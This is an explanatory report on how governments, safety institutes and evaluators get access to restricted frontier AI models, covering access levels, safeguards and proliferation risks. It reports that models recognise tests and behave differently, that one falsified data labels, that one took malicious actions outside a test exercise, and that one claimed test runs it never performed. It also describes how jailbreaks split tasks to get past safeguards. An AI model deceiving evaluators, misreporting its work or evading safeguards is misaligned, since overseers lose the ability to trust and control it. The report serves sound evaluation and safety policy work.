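# Who may test dangerous AI models: access for governments, safety institutes and evaluators, and safeguards against proliferation

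## Dangerous AI models and the bodies that ask to test them

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some are now so capable, especially at breaking into computer networks, that their developers will not release them to everyone. Government safety institutes, security agencies, regulators and private testing organisations ask to examine these models. Without outside testing, the public has only the developer's word for how dangerous a model is and how well it is contained. But each tester given access is another route by which the model, or part of what makes it dangerous, could spread, so someone has to decide who gets access and on what terms.

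A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove the restraints its developer trained in. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud providers control, and sell remote access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request and receives text back, but never receives the weights. The developer can monitor requests, refuse them and close the customer's account.

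Toby Shevlane named and defended this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022), arguing that developers could let people use an AI system through controlled interactions while preventing them from copying or altering it. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside researchers in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and asked what kinds of access those researchers needed.

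Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and developers use several layers of them. The developer first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, read the model's traffic and block or divert suspicious requests. Developers also monitor accounts, and OpenAI applies a stricter refusal rule to those it rates as higher risk.

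For a test, a developer can remove some or all of these layers to produce an unmitigated version. Testers want one because a model's refusal to plan an attack doesn't show whether it could have planned it, which someone who stole the weights would find out. Developers can switch off classifiers by changing the configuration, but removing trained refusals takes a differently trained model, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, one of its restricted models, describes using a helpful-only version for expert probing of chemical and biological weapons risks. That version was an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic expected it to be about as capable as the finished model but did not compare them directly. It still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged the effect too small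 to matter.

### Why developers restrict some models

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a restricted model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced the model and the company's decision not to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, nearly all of them without human steering. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Whoever finds such a flaw can patch it or exploit it, and Anthropic expected less careful actors to have the same ability before long.

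Two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable went on general sale with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of caution and reported that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists are affected more often than that average suggests, because most requests in their field go to the weaker model.

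Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to approved organisations and lifted safeguards to suit each customer. Network defenders got it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for biomedical researchers that would keep the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. The current versions, which Anthropic announced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep the split between Fable, which is open to all users, and Mythos, which organisations must apply for. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards prevent ordinary customers from using the restricted capabilities.

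Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence and recorded one of the sceptics' better arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Outside tests can at least narrow a dispute like this, which a developer's own announcement can't settle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run two relevant tests.

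AISI described the earlier evaluation in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It had built a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had told the model to attack and given it network access, there were no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

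Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that the first version had failed to complete. The newer version also did better than GPT-5.5, which somewhat weakens the sceptics' comparison.

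For its next test, AISI spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on defending networks, helped review the design, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

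The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the models as the public gets them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the other caveats. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which makes it unlike most companies' systems. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

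The router is the most awkward of these because it let the models skip some of the defences the range was supposed to test. It can't explain the whole result, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and never got through.

AISI took the outcome as support for OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating only to a model that, without human help, can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests models for cyber risk, suggests a somewhat lower limit on GPT-6 Astra's capability. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened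 one. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened". A government that read only one assessment would see the model differently depending on which it read. This is a fair argument for admitting more than one tester.

### What the applicants want to learn

Safety institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), want to know what a model could do at its worst and whether its safeguards hold, which require different versions of the model. AISI tested the Astra models with safeguards off to measure their abilities, and Fable 5 with safeguards on to see whether they held. In a brief first test of Fable 5, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. A public bug bounty had found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to Anthropic, and the other outside teams the company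 engaged had found none on long tasks. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator.

Security agencies want to know what attackers will soon be able to do and what defenders should fix first. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. But some of these agencies also have an offensive role, so a developer can't assume that an agency studying a model wants only to defend against it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, whose work includes offensive operations. Anthropic wrote in April that it had been discussing Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials.

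Regulators focus more narrowly on whether the developer did what the law requires. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Regulators can check much of a developer's compliance from documents, and they need the model itself mostly when they doubt those documents.

Private evaluators are non-governmental organisations, separate from the developer, that test models to check particular claims, often in one speciality. For Anthropic's Mythos 5, the non-profit METR examined whether the model could take over or greatly speed up AI research, and the consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of specialists in biological defence. Private evaluators still do a modest share of the work, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card itself.

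### Investigating a model and using it

A much larger group of organisations wants to use restricted models for their own work. A bank that runs Mythos to examine its own code needs a dependable service for months, with the relevant safeguards lifted, but doesn't need a helpful-only version or access to the model's internals. An evaluator is studying the model itself, so it has to try to make the model misbehave, may need versions that no customer gets, and must be free to publish unfavourable findings.

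Anthropic first released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations were due to join.

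Most of this is plainly use rather than testing. Partners scan software for flaws and repair them, and by late May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to the company's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the total for vulnerabilities of all kinds had passed 100,000, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). But the same work also produced evidence about the model. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and the flaws partners found showed what Mythos could do on real software, which no simulated network can show.

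But Glasswing has large gaps as an investigation. The partners used Mythos for the job it was best at, on Anthropic's terms, and their task did not include testing whether the model would deceive its operators or help someone make a pathogen. The number of flaws found also needs to be compared with the number a cheaper model would have found in the same code.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three tiers of access for vetted security teams, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Reuters said the scheme lets professionals "test" the models with fewer safeguards, but they will mostly be using the models to test software, either their own or other people's. A developer can therefore give about two hundred organisations access to its most dangerous model without any of them having checked the developer's safety claims.

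### Four things that can proliferate

Proliferation here means the spread of a dangerous model, its capabilities, or the knowledge needed to reproduce or misuse it. A precaution against one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

Losing a model's weights is the worst case, because nobody can recall a copy and whoever holds it can remove the safeguards. A tester who works through an API never holds the weights, but they could be stolen even if there were no testers. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this.

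Someone who never gets the model file may still build a reconstruction, meaning a model close to the original. One method is distillation, which requires only a large number of the original model's outputs. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and warned that anyone who succeeded could release the resulting model without appropriate safeguards. Details of how a developer trained its model would also help a rival, and an investigator with deep access might learn some of them.

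Use of a model's capabilities can spread without anyone copying the weights. An approved user may use the model for crime, or a criminal may steal an approved user's login. This kind of leak is easier to stop than the loss of the weights because closing the account ends it, but whoever obtained a working exploit or a list of unpatched flaws still has it. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

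The last of the four is knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards. A jailbreak can be short enough to pass on in a message, and finding one is a tester's job. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, a universal jailbreak for Fable could give any paying customer much of what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. A tester who reports a jailbreak privately makes the model safer, because the developer can then fix it. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every jailbreak, but it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

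## Deciding how much access an investigation needs

Every grant of access adds to these risks, so it makes sense to decide what testers need to find out before deciding what access to give them. Access can mean three days with a login or a month with the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three things that a developer can grant separately: use of the model, information about how the developer built and tested it, and time.

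### What the three levels allow

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues include in this category access to helpful-only versions, snapshots from earlier in training, and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They also include the ability to turn the classifiers on or off. A tester with only black-box access can therefore test a model with every safeguard off.

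Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internals and change the model in some ways. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. White-box access adds full use of the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and of the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internal numbers would change its output. Testers can also fine-tune the model towards any goal that can be written as a formula.

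Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Use of the model | Main information | Time | When the authors think it suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
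| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Tool settings, detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, the classifiers themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | Large jumps where the release decision depends on the results, or where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

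The access levels are less distinct than their labels suggest. AL1 is described as giving "minimal" information, but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere counts as "substantial" disclosure. AL1 and AL2 do not differ on time. The authors designed the levels partly to match three standards of access in the EU's code of practice, which may explain these inconsistencies, and they expect to revise them. They also say that a developer can mix levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model but few documents. Mixing levels seems the better way to use the scheme.

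Some combinations of access work better than others. Extra information is less valuable in a short test, because a tester with one week won't finish hundreds of pages of internal reports. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 3% of the time, a tester who can only sample answers must ask the question hundreds of times to estimate that rate, while a tester with log-probabilities can read it almost at once. Log-probabilities help much less with tasks that take the model thousands of steps, such as breaking into a network. If testers can't look inside a model for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, no number of documents will make up for it.

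### Which question needs which access

To find out the most a model can do, a tester needs at least a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, and preferably its chain of thought. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share weights, shows how badly testing a filtered version can mislead. On cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the weaker model it falls back to. Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, wrote working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials.

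Refusals cause a similar problem even without classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge involved in creating a biological threat. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But Astra refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. The true score is somewhere in between, so OpenAI can't tell from this test whether the model exceeds the baseline.

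A helpful-only version may not show a model's full capability either. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35. It is worth testing both, as SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, did for Astra. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, longer runs or fine-tuning might raise the scores. Fine-tuning is the main reason to go from AL1 to AL2 for this question.

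By contrast, a test of whether the safeguards hold requires access to the final configuration, with every filter on, because results from an earlier build may not carry over. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to properly test the final configuration. The evidence that the fix worked was therefore OpenAI's own statement and the red-teaming it had commissioned.

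Black-box access is enough to show that safeguards fail, because one working jailbreak is proof. Showing that they hold is much harder. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Its testers did produce working exploits in four sessions, by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models would do about as well unaided. If that is right, the four exploits don't matter much, but a tester needs access to the weaker model and a few extra days to check.

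Deeper access makes a failed attack more informative. A tester who can see the classifiers' scores knows how close each attempt came and can adjust the next one. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI such scores, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they are weak. If testers with that information can't break the safeguards, an ordinary attacker probably can't either.

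Developers may also claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model by filtering its training data or training it to forget. Conversation alone can't confirm this, because a model that has the knowledge but never shows it gives the same answers as one that lacks it. A helpful-only version doesn't solve this problem, since it removes only the refusals. Investigators need to be able to fine-tune the model, so they need at least AL2 access. If a little training on harmless, related material brings the dangerous answers back, the knowledge was still there. If the answers return only after training on the dangerous material itself, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have learned them from that training.

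It would also help to know how much dangerous text got past the data filters, but Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had disclosed this. The amount matters most for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can fine-tune them, but it also matters for closed models that someone might steal.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers also want to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people it works for. Tests can show this only if the model behaves the same way in them as it does elsewhere, but recent models often write in their chain of thought that they are probably being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in testing for deception, found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum.

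Apollo had also given Astra a simulated research task, in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra had so often recognised that it was being tested and the testing had lasted only three days.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack targets only when it has correctly identified them as fake. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into someone else's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often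 considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI couldn't say how far this had influenced its actions.

Testers need at least the raw chain of thought to notice any of this. But it shows only what the model writes down, so a tester who finds no mention of a test may wrongly conclude that the model behaved naturally.

### The case for white-box access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so finding no problem may just mean that nobody tried the right one. Charnock and colleagues, whose group includes Casper, cite that paper as showing that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. They also cite later experiments in which researchers altered models' internals and exposed dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning had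 missed.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, May 2026) adds the problem that models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argues that this happens because models have become better at reasoning about their own circumstances, so the problem should grow as they improve. More capable models should also be better at keeping signs of this recognition out of their chain of thought. A deceptive model could then behave well in every test and badly once released. Apollo concludes that testers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. As an evaluator, Apollo stands to gain from better access, but experimental evidence supports its argument.

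In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic also examined the model's activations with small classifiers called probes and a tool that turns activations into text, and found unspoken signs that it recognized a test in 6.5% of cases. In a separate analysis with a newer tool for turning activations into text, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time.

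Researchers have to intervene in a model's workings to show that recognising a test changes what it does, because these figures alone don't show that. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 while it worked. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An ordinary API customer can't run either experiment.

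Anthropic's September system card gives more detailed examples. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in English, on transcripts from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In one transcript, the model supported an emotionally dependent user well over many simulated months. The NLA repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise, though nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. In another, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its test runs. It had run no tests, and at that point the NLA described the model as inventing an experiment.

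Outputs alone did not reveal everything in these cases, but the findings are modest. Anthropic looked mainly at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the findings don't show how common such behaviour is. In the game example, the model had no tools for running code, and a careful reader could have caught the false claim without white-box access. The activations added a reason to think the model was lying rather than mistaken. An NLA's description can also be wrong, since it is the output of a trained system. Anthropic did not consider any of these cases a sign of significant misalignment.

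The published white-box findings come from developers studying their own models, sometimes with a partner, or from researchers using models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used white-box access to a closed model. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders would find things the developers missed, though it is plausible.

Apollo Research also asks for less access than AL3. At minimum, it wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the intermediate activations. If a developer can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent method. This amounts to AL2 plus activations, and doesn't require access to weights or gradients.

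Developers can object that even this is too much to ask. Deeper access can reveal more about a model's design, and somebody has to build the interface, vet the testers and supervise their work, often when the staff who could do it are preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think developers can manage them with measures that other industries already use, such as a dedicated liaison and temporary accounts. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today.

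The objection that many evaluators couldn't use what they were given is harder to answer. Activation patterns differ between models, and OpenAI has to train its own activation classifiers separately for each one. An outside team would probably need to do the same before it could measure anything, and Apollo's three days with Astra would not have left much time for that. Borrowing the developer's tools would be quicker, but the evaluator would then be relying on the developer to help check its own model. For a team without specialists in model internals, two more weeks at AL1 would probably be more useful than access to activations.

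### How much access evaluators have had

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared outside testing at eight developers, relying heavily on the companies' survey answers. No developer reported giving testers anything deeper than black-box access. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai offered a helpful-only or base model. Google DeepMind turned off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

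AL2 is not unheard of, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI had previously allowed fine-tuning and access to log-probabilities.

The longest tests in the comparison lasted two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. The xAI figure is hard to check because the company didn't name its evaluators. It also conflicts with a finding by Charnock and colleagues two months later that no frontier developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days.

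The periods reported for particular models are mostly shorter. The fullest public list is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked. Its entries for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree with the other sources. The table adds two models from September 2026.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
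| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 working days | Anthropic |
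| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |

Developers often don't disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical. But none of them reaches the 20 working days that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and the periods show no sign of getting longer as models become more dangerous. Lack of time has already prevented at least one assessment. Apollo decided not to give a formal opinion on Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

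When METR assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It then used its ten days of access, with the model's reasoning visible, to run a few tests of its own. This let METR cover much more than it could have by testing alone, but much of its evidence came from the company it was assessing.

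A safety institute can also lose access from one model to the next. AISI tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not include the institute in pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety institute has ten working days with a new model that is probably very good at hacking, and enough staff for one thorough test. The developer offers either the filtered version it plans to sell or a version without safeguards.

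GPT-6 Astra's test results varied greatly with the level of access. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be used. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. A team testing only the standard version could have accurately reported that the model hardly ever writes exploits. The Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, but it still has some safeguards, and a version without them might complete considerably more.

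The institute should normally choose the unmitigated version. It can buy access to the filtered version after launch, when the developer can still repair the filters, but only the developer can provide the unmitigated one. Testing it also helps determine how strong the filters need to be and how well the developer must protect the weights.

The institute might spend the first two days connecting the model to its tools and checking that it no longer refuses, and the next five testing its attacks against practice networks, with many attempts running at once. If the model succeeds one time in ten, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent attempts is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten attempts but only 4% for thirty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price thirty attempts would cost about $5,000. The developer's limit on requests is likely to be a bigger obstacle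 than money, so the institute should ask for a higher limit before the ten days begin.

That leaves three days for reading the failed attempts and repeating some of them. The chain of thought should help the team work out whether the model reached the limit of its ability, refused partway through or ran into a broken tool. Without that check, the institute could conclude that the model is safe when the test set-up was faulty.

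The answer changes if the developer already accepts that the model is dangerous and intends to sell it behind filters, as Anthropic does with Fable. Another set of successful attacks would add little, so the institute should spend its ten days on the final filtered version. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, about nine working days for one person, so a small team could make a serious attempt in ten days. If the team found no jailbreak, the institute could report how much effort the filters had withstood, but it would have learned almost nothing about what a thief could do with the weights.

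## Estimating what a grant of access could spread

Once a tester has explained what access it needs, the developer has to estimate what that access could let out. The most detailed public attempt at such an estimate is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper lists what can go wrong when outsiders test a closed model and rates how much each form of access contributes to each danger.

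RUSI convened a taskforce of evaluators, AI developers, cybersecurity specialists and policy researchers. The authors heard from 39 experts through its three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and some separate consultations. Participants helped develop the ratings and commented on drafts between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper early in 2026. The ratings are therefore informed opinion, supported by published research and reported incidents where the authors could find any. Nobody counted how often tests had led to leaks, and developers disclose too little about incidents for outsiders to do so.

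### Seven risks and an outcome

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy of the model. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer trained the model to build something similar. Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor, so that everyone who uses it afterwards gets the altered version. A safety bypass gets round the model's safeguards without changing the model, either through a jailbreak or through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read.

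The other categories are familiar from ordinary computer security. Accidental exposure is a mistake, such as leaving a file in an open folder. Credential compromise means an outsider gets a tester's login, and access persistence means the login still works after the test ends. The authors expect stolen logins and lingering access to make every other risk worse. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the seven risks, though it has its own column in their ratings.

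They also count both distillation and copying the weights as theft, so a "medium" rating for theft can refer to either. This can mislead, because a distilled model may be weaker than the original.

### The ratings

The Access–Risk Matrix is the paper's table of ratings. The text gives six access types in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows: querying the model, reading its internals, altering its internals, and access to its configuration (such as the system prompt), its training data, its evaluation data and results, the tools connected to it, and the computers it runs on.

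A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps noticeably without being a main route, and low means it helps only slightly or indirectly. Although the ratings are called severity levels, they cover only how much the access contributes, not how likely a tester is to abuse it or how bad the result would be. A developer therefore can't add the ratings up, or assume that a "high" for one risk is as serious as a "high" for another.

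The rows for querying, reading and altering a model differ most in ways that matter to testers.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Altering its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction | Low | Medium | N/A |
| Manipulation | N/A | N/A | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
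| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | N/A | High |

Querying gets a high rating for safety bypass because anyone who can send the model text can look for jailbreak wording that gets around its training, and can learn something from each refusal. The rating for theft is only medium because the tester receives the model's answers but not its weights. Distillation is possible, but it takes many queries, which a developer can cap or notice.

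Theft becomes a high risk once a tester can read the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Accidental exposure is also a high risk, because someone can leave a weights file in badly configured cloud storage. But this row is too broad, because it groups the weights with activations, which a developer can supply for particular prompts without handing over the file. Apollo Research's request for activations but not weights belongs in this row, yet it carries much less risk of theft than access to the weights. Some risk remains even then. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others stole part of a commercial language model without any such access to its internals.

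Someone who can alter a model's internals can train away its refusals, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2 in an experiment that Hurel and colleagues cite. The model will then help with anything it is able to do, so bypass and weaponisation are rated high. Manipulation is also rated high because a backdoor, unlike a jailbreak, outlasts the session and stays in the model until somebody finds it, and a tester who keeps the access can add more. The manipulation rating assumes that the tester works on the copy the developer will release. If the developer makes a separate copy for the test and deletes it afterwards, a planted backdoor can't reach customers.

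Hurel and colleagues consider altering a model's internals the riskiest form of access overall, and querying and evaluation results the least risky. This order is roughly what one would expect, but the cells marked "N/A" need careful reading. Lingering access to a model's internals has no rating, though a tester who could still read the weights a month after the test would plainly be a problem. Stolen logins have no rating in the row on connected tools, even though that row includes login tokens. Hurel and colleagues write that both risks amplify threats across every access type, so "N/A" can't mean that a developer may ignore them.

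The paper acknowledges most of its limits. It calls the ratings indicative and says that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google funded the project and, as a developer of frontier models, has to decide on such access requests itself, although the paper argues against blanket restrictions. The paper also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement. A government tester might protect a model better than a small non-profit could, but it may also have its own uses for what it learns, a risk that none of the seven categories quite covers.

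### Rating a request

Suppose an evaluator asks for two weeks of access to fine-tune an unmitigated version of a new model. The evaluator wants to check the developer's claim to have removed dangerous biological knowledge, and talking to the model isn't enough to do that.

Fine-tuning alters the model's internals, and the evaluator will also have to query the model to see what the training changed. In the matrix, the request therefore rates high for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and lingering access. Safety bypass matters less than usual because the developer has already removed the safeguards. Manipulation threatens customers only if the altered copy could reach them, and the developer can easily keep that copy separate.

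Weaponisation and lingering access are the main risks, and each makes the other worse. If the fine-tuning works, the evaluator will have made a more dangerous model than the one it received. That model will stay on the developer's servers until someone deletes it, and anyone with a working login can use it. Credential compromise is rated only medium, but a stolen login to this model would do far more damage than one to the version on sale.

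The training examples are also a risk, though the matrix doesn't rate reconstruction in this row. If a few hundred examples restore the dangerous knowledge in one model, they might also restore it in others, including ones with downloadable weights.

The evaluator could ask for less access by sending the developer a fixed set of harmless, related examples, having the developer fine-tune a separate copy on them, and then questioning that copy for three working days from a prepared list. Because the evaluator would no longer alter anything itself, its access would count as querying. Weaponisation and lingering access would drop from high to medium, and manipulation would no longer apply. If the login worked only during three eight-hour days, a thief could use it for at most 24 hours, 93% less than the 336 hours in two weeks. Monitoring would also be easier, since any question not on the list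 would stand out.

The narrow request gives the evaluator weaker evidence. The evaluator has to trust the developer to run the training as asked, and it gets one attempt. If the dangerous answers don't come back, the knowledge may be gone, or the evaluator may have chosen poor examples. A second and third round with new examples would help, but would take a few more days. The narrow request is still the better place to start, because if harmless examples did bring the answers back, that would show the model still had the knowledge, and nobody would need the wider access.

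### How the ratings compare with real leaks

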